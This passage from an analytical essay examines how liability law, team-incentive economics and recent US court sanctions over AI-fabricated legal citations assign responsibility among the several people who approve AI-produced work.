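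So the full-consequence premise gets only partial support from liability law.

### How sharing a loss can weaken care

Shared liability also raises a worry about incentives, which economists have analysed since around 1980. Suppose three people can each make a check that costs them $2,000 in time and effort. Each check cuts the expected loss by $5,000, for instance by lowering the chance of a $900,000 loss by one in 180. Together the three checks cost $6,000 and save $15,000 in expected losses, so they are well worth making.

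If the three split any loss equally, regardless of what each of them did, someone who skips a check saves $2,000 and adds a third of $5,000, about $1,667, to their expected payment. Skipping saves them about $333 overall whether or not the others check, so nobody checks. Each person then saves $2,000 but expects to pay an extra $5,000, which leaves each of them $3,000 worse off than if they had all checked.

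Each person has less reason to check when the group is larger. Skipping the check would cost each person who skipped it $2,500 in a group of two, so both would check, but only $125 in a group of forty.

Now suppose only the people who skipped a check have to pay. Skipping costs at least $5,000 and still saves only $2,000, so everyone checks, and would do so even in a group of forty. Basing liability on breach of a personal duty removes the dilution that came from basing it on shares of the loss in the first version.

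Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general result about the first situation. A team produces something together, and an outsider can see the total but not what each member did. Holmstrom showed that no rule for dividing exactly what the team produces will get every member to put in the right amount of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, works through the proof. Let *x* be the value of what the team produces and *sᵢ(x)* the amount that member *i* receives. Member *i* will make the right effort only if they keep the full dollar from each extra dollar their effort produces:

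$$s_i'(x) = 1 \quad \text{for every member } i.$$

But if the members divide exactly what they produce, then each extra dollar can be handed out only once:

$$s_1'(x) + s_2'(x) + \dots + s_n'(x) = 1.$$

The two conditions can't both hold when there is more than one member. Border labels this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and then gives a longer one that covers all of them. Its idea is that if nobody knows who slacked off, each person's pay has to fall by enough to deter that person. In the example, deterring three people takes a penalty of at least $2,000 each, or $6,000 in total, which is more than the $5,000 that a skipped check adds to the expected loss.

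(Two people would need only $4,000 between them, which is why equal sharing worked for two. Holmstrom's theorem rules that out because it assumes effort can vary continuously, and the last bit of effort is worth only what it costs.)

One solution is to make each of the three pay the full loss. Skipping would then cost a skipper $5,000 again, even if nobody could find out who had skipped. But together they would pay three times the loss, which a court awarding compensation won't normally order. An employer has more freedom, because it can withhold a bonus from all three or give them all a warning, and neither has to add up to $900,000. Holmstrom argued that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships, since partners divide everything they earn among themselves.

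Economists call this "breaking the budget". It supports the full-consequence premise, because a warning does not have to be divided among the people who receive it. But it also punishes people who did their checks. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally produce the right effort from people who dislike risk. Among schemes that divide the total exactly, Rasmusen found that the one that works in the widest range of cases is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member of the team when the result is bad. A firm seems unlikely to adopt such a contract for its reviewers.

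### Why a personal duty changes the result

The other half of the example, where only skippers pay, goes back to Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, restates their result and proves it in a simple model. Two people, X and Y, choose how much care to take, *x* and *y*, at a cost of *w* per unit. An accident costs *A* and happens with probability *P(x, y)*, which falls as either takes more care. The total cost to society is

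$$L(x,y) = wx + wy + A\,P(x,y).$$

The court sets its standard of due care at *x\** and *y\**, the levels of care that minimize this total. Anyone who meets the standard pays nothing. If only one person falls short, that person pays all of *A*. If both fall short, they split *A* by any rule the court chooses.

If Y takes due care, a careless X would bear the whole cost of an accident. X's own costs are then the same as the costs X imposes on society, so X takes due care too. Nor can both settle into being careless. For each to prefer carelessness, each must expect to pay less in total than due care would cost. Their combined costs would then be less than *wx\** + *wy\**, which is impossible because *x\** and *y\** were chosen to make the total as small as possible.

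The same reasoning applies to the three checks. If all three people skip their checks, together they face $15,000 in extra expected losses. However the court divides that, at least one person pays $5,000 or more and would rather have spent $2,000 on a check. So as long as careful people owe nothing, it doesn't matter much how the law splits the loss among careless people, even if the client can pick one of them to pay for everything.

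In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) concluded that several of the ways common-law courts apportion damages are inefficient. In a later chapter, they illustrate the problem with two firms that dump waste in the same landfill, one of which is careful while the other dumps too much. Under joint and several liability, the careless firm pays for all the extra damage. Under several liability with shares set by the amount of waste, part of the extra damage counts as the careful firm's share. The careful firm owes nothing because it wasn't negligent, so the victim bears that part.

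If several liability split the $5,000 loss equally among the three checkers, a lone skipper would pay $1,667, the client would lose the other $3,333, and skipping would be worthwhile again. But this happens only because the court assigned shares to people who did their checks. If it assigned shares by fault, the lone skipper would be wholly at fault and pay the full $5,000, and several liability would work just as well here.

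Under strict liability, by contrast, no proof of fault is needed, so each firm pays its share of the damage however careful it was. In the landfill model, where each extra unit of waste does more damage than the last, both firms then dump too much, whether liability is several or joint and several. Strict liability gives a firm good reason to be careful when it pays for all the damage, but less reason when it shares the cost with others.

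### What has to be true for this to work

The result for personal duties holds only under several conditions. The court has to set the standard of care at the right level and be able to see whether each person met it. The people involved have to know this in advance and care about a 1 percent chance of losing $500,000 exactly as much as a certain loss of $5,000. They also have to be able to pay, and the victim has to sue.

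Unprovable fault is the most serious problem for an approval chain. If skipping a check saves someone $2,000 and exposes them to $5,000 in liability only when the skip can be proved, then a 40 percent chance of proof makes the expected cost of skipping 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000, the same as the saving. If the chance is lower, people skip. Mistakenly holding people liable who did check also weakens the incentive, because checking no longer keeps them safe.

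Golding's paper is mainly about this problem. If the defendants can't predict the court's errors any better than the court can, and the errors are not too large, the court can usually adjust its standard so that people still take the right amount of care, with or without contribution. If the defendants know more than the court, contribution can work better, because the court can adjust how they share the loss as well as the standard. An approval chain looks more like the second case, because the reviewer knows whether they opened the accounts, while the court sees only a ticked box.

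**Insolvency** makes the result fail even when proof is perfect. Someone with $90,000 can't lose more than that. If skipping a check saves them $2,000 and raises the chance of a $900,000 loss by one in 180, it adds only $500 to what they can expect to pay. Only someone with more than $360,000 to lose would make the check. Most employees have much less than that within a court's reach, so damages alone would be a poor way to make reviewers careful, even if clients did sue them.

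One person's insolvency can also affect another's behaviour. Suppose three people each owe a $300,000 share of a $900,000 loss, and one of them is a manager with $400,000. Under several liability, the manager can pay that share and has reason to keep it down. Under joint and several liability, if the others are bankrupt, the manager owes the full $900,000 and gains nothing by reducing the loss to $500,000, since either amount would take everything the manager has. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. But a manager who can pay the whole loss will be more careful under joint and several liability than under several liability. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better.

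**Insurance** pays the client even if the analyst is bankrupt. But if the insurer covers the whole loss and charges careful and careless people the same premium, people will skip checks because doing so costs them nothing. Insurers can respond by making the insured pay part of each loss, by charging more after a claim, or by refusing cover for reports that nobody checked. Making the insured pay part of the loss would work alone only if that part were large. In the example, it would have to be more than $360,000 of a $900,000 loss before a $2,000 check was worth making. Requiring the checks as a condition of cover is much more effective, and it is another case of liability following a personal duty.

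An employer is in some ways the insurer of its employees. Under vicarious liability, the employer pays the $900,000 and the employees don't, so their incentive to check comes from how the employer treats people who skip checks. The employer has good reason to want the checks, since each one takes $2,000 of work and saves it $5,000. It can give employees the same incentive by imposing a consequence they would pay more than $2,000 to avoid, scaled up if it catches only some of those who skip. To do this, it must be able to tell who skipped. The economic case for approval chains therefore relies on the matching premise at least as much as on the full-consequence premise.

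### Who the newer AI rules reach

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. Liability also extends to makers of defective components, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors and online platforms. A company that puts its own name on someone else's AI system counts as the manufacturer, and so does one that substantially modifies a system before supplying it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that date.

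Those who make or sell AI systems are mostly companies. An individual who does so as a business could be liable too, but an employee doesn't become a manufacturer by checking or approving what an AI system produces.

If several of these businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable. Whoever pays can then seek reimbursement from the others under national law. But a manufacturer that builds a small software maker's component into its own product can't reclaim money from that maker if it agreed by contract not to.

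Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same even if a third party's act or omission, such as a human checker missing the defect, contributed to the damage. If a defective diagnostic system misreads a scan and a hospital doctor approves the result without looking, the manufacturer still owes the patient for the full damage, though it may have a claim against the hospital under national law. Only fault by the patient, or by someone the patient is responsible for, can reduce what the manufacturer owes.

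None of this would help the consulting client. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that spend money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, and according to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. A business that overpays because of a bad report has to rely on its contract or on national negligence law, neither of which the Directive changes.

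In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have strengthened the procedural position of people bringing non-contractual claims over AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). Such claims can be brought against any company or individual at fault. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among member states, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. For now, a claimant who wants to prove that a particular reviewer was negligent has to do so under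 national rules.

California has taken a narrower approach that does reach individuals. *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Nothing limits this rule to companies, so it would apply to the analyst who asked for the draft as well as to the firm. It is less clear whether a manager who only read the summary page "used" the AI.

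The defence that AB 316 rules out was already weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had used the defence successfully. The analysis cites an attempt by Air Canada, which told a British Columbia tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

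Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final law expressly allows such evidence. So the analyst can't blame the AI system, but can still argue that the reviewer and the manager were also at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the error. The law doesn't change what claimants have to prove.

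Arguments about foreseeability could become the main way people avoid liability. Reed and colleagues point out that people are not automatically liable when an agent or a machine they use goes wrong. Liability depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took, and Reed and colleagues think AI agents are often too unpredictable for that test to work well. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that only the *kind* of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it came about, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. They seem clearly right about the false growth figure, since anyone who works with AI drafts should know that some of the numbers will be wrong. They are less clearly right when an agent does something nobody has seen an agent do before.

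Strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent would avoid that argument, and Blycha and colleagues describe it as an open legal question. It would be simplest where one company controls the whole process, but often none does. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the limits of their models but not how others will use them, while users know their own purposes but not the models' limits. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and give the other companies duties that match what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The economic analysis favours this approach over dividing every loss in fixed proportions, which would give three companies the same reason to skip a check as three reviewers who share a loss.

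## Court rulings on AI-written filings signed by several lawyers

Since 2023, judges have dealt with hundreds of filings that cite cases an AI system made up. Some of those filings carried the names of several lawyers, who had drafted them, edited them, approved them or merely let a colleague add their names. In these cases, the court had to decide who was responsible for what the AI system produced.

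### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most filings in American federal courts. A lawyer who signs or files a document, or later argues for it, certifies to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. A made-up case is not existing law, and an honest belief that it was real is no defence, because the test is what a reasonable lawyer would have filed. Relying on a colleague's check is no defence either, because the duty cannot be delegated.

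A court applying Rule 11 first decides whether somebody violated the rule, and then chooses a sanction, which must be no heavier than needed to deter that person and others in a similar position. The court can sanction a lawyer, a law firm or a client. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a firm is jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees.

Since 1993, however, Rule 11 has not applied to motions about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other. The committee behind that change expected the discovery rules to deal with misconduct in such motions. But in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama pointed out that those rules provide no way to punish a false statement of law in a discovery motion. She thought this gap was probably an accident and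 held that she had no authority to close it.

A judge can then use local rules, or the court's inherent power to discipline the lawyers who appear before it. In Alabama's federal courts, the inherent power requires bad faith, or conduct reckless enough to amount to bad faith. A merely careless lawyer would violate Rule 11 in an ordinary motion but could escape sanctions in a discovery motion.

### How five false citations got past three lawyers

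Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers from Butler Snow, a large firm, filed two discovery motions. One asked for permission to question Johnson under oath, and the other asked the court to make him answer written questions and hand over documents. Together, the motions contained five false citations.

William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to two supervising partners. Matthew Reeves oversaw the day-to-day work, and William Lunsford led the practice group. Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases that supported two of the arguments, added the citations it gave him without looking them up, and returned the drafts to Cranford. Cranford corrected grammar and typing errors and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added.

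Lunsford never read the motion about questioning Johnson. He received the other motion on a Sunday evening and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. He had looked mainly at the facts and the headings. Lunsford explained in a sworn declaration that Reeves had already reviewed the document, and that he would have read it more closely if he had been the only reviewer. He was describing diffusion of responsibility, but this is one person's account, written under threat of sanctions. Experiments are better evidence of whether people generally check less when others check too.

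Lunsford also said that in his group, whoever adds a citation makes sure it is right, so he would not have expected Cranford to recheck a senior colleague's work. This practice defined a duty of a sort, but its weakness was that nobody checked Reeves's work. The draft went to the supervisors for review, Reeves added the errors, and it then went back to Cranford, who didn't think it was his place to look for them.

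Reeves asked to take the blame alone. Judge Manasco refused, and found that the conduct of each of the three amounted to bad faith. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from his firm. Cranford had signed and filed motions whose errors a spot check would have exposed. Lunsford had let his name go on both motions without verifying anything or asking anyone else to. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and their other licensing authorities. They also had to send her order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every other case they were working on.

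The court gave all three men the same sanctions, even though one had used ChatGPT, one had proofread the result and one had skimmed one of the two motions. It did not reduce anyone's penalty on the grounds that two others were also at fault. The full-consequence premise predicts this outcome, and the ruling shows that a court can reach it.

The judge also had to work out which of the five lawyers named on one or both motions belonged in the group of three. There was no audit trail built for the purpose, so she relied on sworn declarations in which the lawyers reconstructed their emails and drafts. From these she could tell who had received, changed and approved each draft. Cranford had received Reeves's additions to one motion as tracked changes, so he could see exactly which citations were new.

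The same declarations cleared two people who would have seemed responsible from the names on the motions alone. Daniel Chism, an associate, was copied on the emails and named on one motion, but he had not drafted, revised or reviewed either of them. He supervised nobody, and nothing suggested that he had let anyone else use his signature. Cranford had put Lynette Potter's name on the other motion by mistake, and she knew nothing about either motion until the court demanded an explanation.

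This is good evidence for the matching premise, but it was an easy test. Reeves admitted everything, and nobody disputed the order of events. The court did not sanction Chism and Potter because nothing in the record contradicted their sworn statements. The record did contain a mistake about the date of the Sunday email. Lunsford's declaration dates it to 18 May, six days after the motion was filed, while Cranford's puts it on 11 May. The mistake didn't matter in this case, but it might have if Lunsford had denied seeing the draft before it was filed.

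Judge Manasco also released Butler Snow, concluding that the firm had acted reasonably. In June 2023 it had warned all its lawyers that language models can produce convincing but false research, and had required anyone using them to get written permission and check the results fully. After the errors came to light, it paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to review the team's earlier work. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Butler Snow acknowledged that under Rule 11 it would normally have shared responsibility for what its lawyers did. But Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, so the judge considered only whether the firm itself had acted in bad faith. That gap in the rule is probably part of the reason the firm was released.

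The clean result of that review offers limited reassurance, because a missing check can go unnoticed as long as the citations are sound. Cranford was already in the habit of not checking his supervisors' citations, which seems to have done no harm while they took them from earlier briefs. The citations became less reliable once ChatGPT was used, but nobody adjusted the checking.

### The same finding with no individual penalties

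Eleven weeks before *Johnson*, a similar failure in California ended differently. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal court had appointed a special master, an outside official who handles part of a case for the judge. Berman's *This Was a Collective Debacle* quotes the special master's May 2025 order at length.

The plaintiff's lawyers came from two firms. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to the other firm without mentioning the AI. The lawyers there wrote the brief from the outline without asking where the research had come from, and nobody at either firm checked it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

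The special master could not find two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers about them. The same day, the firm that had written the brief removed those two citations and resubmitted it with about half a dozen AI errors remaining. An associate thanked the special master by email for catching the errors and gave the impression that the citations were now in order, but did not mention AI. The special master considered this resubmission perhaps the worst part, since the lawyers had been told of the problem and could have fixed it.

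The special master found that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way that amounted to bad faith, a finding Judge Manasco later made about Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford individually. The special master, however, called the episode "a collective debacle", imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, and avoided "name-and-shame" treatment of the whole team. The order instead struck out several briefs, denied the plaintiff the discovery at issue, and required payment of $31,100 ($26,100 in special master's fees and $5,000 in defence costs). Berman describes the money as assessed against the plaintiff, but the order refers to payments from the lawyers and their firms, and the Alabama court later described the whole sum as falling on the two firms.

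The special master had no trouble working out who did what, though critics of approval chains could cite this case as an example of what they fear. The most senior lawyer on the team swore that the process "broke down at several levels across both firms", and accepted responsibility for hiding the use of AI, for not checking, and for not supervising the checking. Everyone involved explained themselves. The lawyers were still answerable, but the special master chose not to impose consequences on any individual. The client, who had not written any of the brief, lost the dispute over discovery.

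Both the special master and Judge Manasco accepted that the lawyers before them were sincere, so remorse does not seem to explain the difference between the two rulings. The special master found the lawyers' admissions "full, fair, and sincere" and did not want to punish them further. Judge Manasco accepted that the lawyers were sincerely sorry but still sanctioned them. Three hours after she ordered Lunsford to explain the citations, he made things worse for himself by asking to miss the hearing. Reeves and Cranford did nothing like that, yet they received the same sanctions.

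The firms' conduct explains more. Butler Snow had a policy and Reeves broke it, so the failure looks like the fault of particular people. In *Lacey*, the errors passed from one firm to another, and both missed chances to catch them.

The special master and Judge Manasco differed most over what deters lawyers. The special master reasoned that lawyers would stop using unverified AI research if their clients lost a motion or a case because of it. Judge Manasco reviewed a string of rulings with modest fines, along with *Lacey*, and concluded that fines were not working because there were so many cases to review. She also could not count on the client to punish its lawyers, since a representative of Alabama's Attorney General had told her that Lunsford was still the office's preferred lawyer. She therefore imposed no fine and chose sanctions that affect a lawyer's reputation and ability to practise.

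Neither had much evidence. The growing number of cases could mean that fines are too small, but it could also simply reflect many more lawyers using AI. Harsher sanctions have not ended the problem. A Delaware lawyer filed a brief with false citations in January 2026, six months after *Johnson*.

### Five breaches and four fines

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, separates breach from sanction most clearly. Lexos had sued Overstock over patents on changing the cursor's image on a website. Overstock asked the court to exclude the evidence of Lexos's expert witness, who had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Five lawyers signed Lexos's response in July 2025. Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven problems with the legal authority in it, including a nonexistent case and several invented quotations from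 real ones. Three of the invented passages also appeared in another brief the five had signed.

Rule 11 applied because these were not discovery motions, and Judge Robinson held that all five lawyers had violated it. Only one had used ChatGPT, without the others' knowledge, but each had a duty to verify the authorities before signing, and none did. Their seniority and how much they had contributed made no difference to whether they had violated the rule.

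Those things counted only when she turned to sanctions, where she had to consider each lawyer's relative fault.

Sandeep Seth, an outside lawyer with thirty years' experience, received the heaviest sanction. He had written the defective passages after asking ChatGPT for supporting cases twice, the second time telling it to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour. He did not check its output or tell anyone he had used it. His mother and aunt were both gravely ill at the time and died soon afterwards. The judge was sympathetic but noted that he could have asked a colleague for help or the court for more time. Seth also claimed to have written about 95 percent of the brief himself. Every citation specific to the dispute had come from ChatGPT, so the judge took this claim as a sign that he had not grasped how serious the error was. She fined him $5,000, ended his permission to appear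 in the case, and ordered him to report himself to the disciplinary authorities in the states where he was licensed.

Neither Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, nor Kenneth Kula, a senior lawyer at the same Texas firm, Buether Joe, had read the briefs. Kula had been working on a different motion and was abroad on holiday when they were filed. Both said that their firm banned AI in drafting court documents and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. But the ban did not cover Seth, who worked elsewhere, and Joe could not show how the firm enforced it. The judge's main answer was that they did not have to sign. She fined them $3,000 each, noting that neither had admitted to breaching a duty. Joe, who managed the firm, also had to introduce procedures for verifying citations.

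David Cooper was the local counsel. Lawyers from other states may appear in the Kansas court only if a member of its bar also signs their filings and takes a meaningful part in the case. Cooper received the briefs on the day they were due and read them in full, but he did not check the citations because nothing looked suspicious. He knew citations could be wrong because he had caught a faulty one in an earlier draft. The court fined him $1,000, less than Joe and Kula, mainly because he accepted that he had a duty to check and had already acted on it. His firm had adopted an AI policy, and he had decided not to serve as local counsel for a year.

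Michael Doell, a junior lawyer at Buether Joe, paid nothing. He had drafted parts of the other brief without AI and made small corrections to Seth's. His superiors had neither told him nor expected him to question the substance. The judge thought they had put him in an "untenable position" and that public criticism was enough. The judge showed some awareness of the moral crumple zone by imposing the sanctions mostly on people with more power than Doell. Still, a public order now records that he broke the rule by failing to second-guess a lawyer with three decades more experience.

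The fines come to $12,000, but Judge Robinson did not start from $12,000 and divide it. She asked what it would take to deter each person, which is a question about that person's conduct and attitude. Nothing in her reasoning implies that a sixth careless signer would have made the other fines smaller. Unequal sanctions are therefore compatible with the full-consequence premise. (Nobody can say what she would have fined Seth had he signed alone, so the case does not prove that his fine was undiluted.)

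Other judges have also set different fines for lawyers with different roles. The Kansas court cites *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 Wyoming case in which the lawyer who drafted the filing paid $3,000 and the others who signed it paid $1,000 each. It also cites *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, decided in Oklahoma in October 2025, in which the drafter paid $3,000 and a signer who had not reviewed the filing paid $1,000. Counsel of record who had not signed that filing still paid $2,000, more than the signer did.

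Whether a court finds a breach depends on the legal standard as well as on what the lawyers did. Neither Kula in Kansas nor Chism in Alabama had read the filings that bore his name, but Kula paid $3,000 and Chism paid nothing. Chism was junior and apparently had not agreed to the use of his name. But the Alabama judge also had to find something close to bad faith, and the Kansas judge did not. Federal courts disagree even about the standard under Rule 11. When a judge raises the issue without a request from the other side, as happened in Kansas, the federal appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith if the lawyers have had no chance to withdraw the filing. Joe, Kula, Cooper and Doell could plausibly have avoided sanctions under that standard.

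Sanctions for local counsel can vary widely. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, an out-of-state lawyer used AI for the first time, and local counsel filed the result without checking it. The Florida court sanctioned both, with fines between $500 and $1,000. In another case, Jeffrey Goldin had sworn to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that he would remain responsible for the filings of a New York colleague, Yen-Yi Anderson. They submitted at least eight fabricated citations. According to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026), one lawyer had to pay $4,000 and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

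Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware went further in November 2026, finding three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules and imposing $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The judge did not fine the third, local counsel who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. Cooper had to pay $1,000, although his position was almost the same.

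### Supervisors who left the work to others

Lenden Webb, who owns a small California law firm, is the nearest counterpart to the head of the consulting department. In July 2025 his subordinate Katherine Cervantes signed a joint letter to the court about a discovery dispute in a discrimination case against the software company Workday. The letter cited one case that did not exist and misdescribed another. It listed Webb as counsel of record, but he had not read it or supervised Cervantes's use of the AI research tool that contributed to the errors.

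When Magistrate Judge Peter Kang demanded an explanation, Webb assumed the order was not meant for him, because he had done none of the research or drafting. He later stressed that he had trained Cervantes and worked with her for seven years. A salesperson had assured him there was "no way" the tool could invent a case, though he had read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy.

In *Hill v. Workday, Inc.* (2026), Judge Kang of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sanctioned Webb for his own failure, not for a share of Cervantes's. Rule 11 did not apply, so Kang relied on the court's inherent power and on local rules that bind lawyers to California's standards of professional conduct. Those standards require a manager to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers comply with their duties. California's courts treat this as separate from a junior lawyer's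 own duty to be competent, so one false citation can involve a breach of both duties.

Webb had to pay $1,001 without help from his firm. He also had to take four hours of training, half of it on supervising junior staff, and circulate the ruling to his lawyers and paralegals. Judge Kang had sanctioned Cervantes in a separate order the previous September. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) called the case apparently rare because the sanction was mainly for failing to oversee someone else. The sum was modest, and Webb's position differed from the department head's in an important way because his name was on the document.

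Judge Kang's one remaining concern was that Webb had described training courses, a conference and weekly meetings, but no new procedure for personally checking citations in filings that bore his name. The judge's standing order requires anyone who uses AI in a case before him to keep records, such as the prompts they entered, that can prove they used it properly. A court can thus require part of an audit trail in advance, instead of reconstructing it from memory and emails.

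In *Leiske v. Kidd*, another Delaware case, the lawyer who signed the brief had left checking the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The case was in the Court of Chancery, a state court that handles corporate disputes and has its own version of Rule 11. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, signed the brief, which was filed with false citations in January 2026. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of an AI search tool, which he used to draft and shorten arguments.

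Rollo attributed the missed errors to the paralegal's review. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) rejected that excuse because a lawyer cannot fulfill the duty by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program. She was also troubled that the brief, as corrected after the opposing side complained, removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but kept the false descriptions of the law.

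Her order of July 2026 required Rollo to state who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal received, and whether any lawyer had read the cited text. The firm had to produce its AI policies and explain how it had communicated them. In November she fined Rollo $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents.

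The July order required only Rollo and the firm, not the junior lawyer or the paralegal, to show why they should escape sanctions. This departs from the argument for approval chains, in which whoever had the job of checking answers for a failed check. In the Court of Chancery, the signer answered for it, and any consequence for the two people who had the task was left to their employer, as it would be at the consulting firm.

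### The rulings side by side

| Case | Who used AI | Whose names were involved | Who checked the citations | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, May 2025 | One lawyer, who hid it from the firm writing the brief | A team from two law firms | Nobody | $31,100 from the firms, briefs struck out, no individual penalty |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | Reeves | Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford on both motions, Chism and Potter on one each | Nobody | Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford reprimanded, disqualified and referred to the bar; Chism, Potter and the firm released |
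| *Lexos v. Overstock*, February 2026 | Seth | Seth, Joe, Kula, Cooper and Doell | Nobody | Seth $5,000, Joe $3,000, Kula $3,000, Cooper $1,000, Doell no fine; all five publicly admonished |
| *Hill v. Workday*, April 2026 | Cervantes | Cervantes signed, Webb was counsel of record | Nobody | Webb $1,001 and training; Cervantes sanctioned separately |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, November 2026 | Rollo | Rollo signed | Rollo left it to a junior lawyer and a paralegal | Rollo $2,500, no penalty for the firm |

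These cases give little support to two of the worries about many hands. The courts could find out who had done what, and nobody escaped a finding of breach because someone else was checking. The cases give much more support to the worry that people try less when others are involved. Cranford relied on Reeves, Lunsford on Reeves and Cranford, Cooper on Seth and Doell, and Joe and Kula on Seth. All of them were lawyers with a personal duty and a licence at stake, at a time when fake citations were regularly in the news. This casts some doubt on the premise that a personal duty makes people careful, although a collection of failures can't show how many other lawyers were careful because of that duty.

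### How far this carries beyond lawyers

The courts were enforcing duties that most workers do not have. A federal rule, Rule 11, defines in advance what a lawyer's signature certifies, and professional rules add a duty to supervise. Lawyers also need the court's permission to appear before it, so a judge can discipline them without anyone suing. When the manager at the consulting firm signs off on a report, the signature certifies only what the firm's own rules or the contract specify. The firm could copy Rule 11 by making each sign-off a statement that the signer has verified the figures, but it would have to enforce this itself.

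False citations are also unusually easy to prove, because anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a case exists. The opposing side has good reason to look, and opponents found the errors in *Johnson*, *Lexos* and *Leiske*. By contrast, no opponent is searching a confidential report for a wrong growth figure.

Even in court, detecting false citations can be slow or depend on luck. Overstock pointed them out in its reply, but Judge Robinson did not learn of them until she turned to the motions several months later. The special master in *Lacey* was at first persuaded by some of the invented authorities and nearly included them in an order.

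Courts rule only on errors that somebody detects. By November 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had documented 509 cases involving AI-fabricated authorities, according to a newspaper report that the Kansas court cites. That count excludes false citations that nobody noticed and those that a reviewer removed before filing, so nobody can calculate from it how often a second or third signer prevents an error.

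The rulings above also come from trial courts, whose decisions other judges may follow or ignore. Appeals courts have begun to discipline lawyers over AI citations too. In March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2026) publicly admonished Eric Nwaubani over a brief that cited nonexistent opinions. But that opinion isn't binding precedent, and it concerned only one lawyer, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when several people sign.

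## What makes an approval count

In *Lexos*, Judge Robinson could tell two lawyers who hadn't read their own briefs that they did not have to sign. Rule 11 set out what a signature certified, and either lawyer could have looked up the cases in minutes. The consulting firm's reviewer has four minutes per report and no access to the manufacturer's accounts, and so is in a weaker position. Yet the audit trail would have the same entry for this reviewer as for one who had the means to catch the false growth figure.

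Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame include having control over one's conduct and being in a position to foresee its consequences. For someone who approves AI output, these two conditions break down into roughly five.

1. The approver can see the facts that matter.
2. The approver understands them well enough to notice a serious error.
3. The approver has time to look.
4. The approver can refuse without suffering for it.
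5. The approver knows what the signature asserts.

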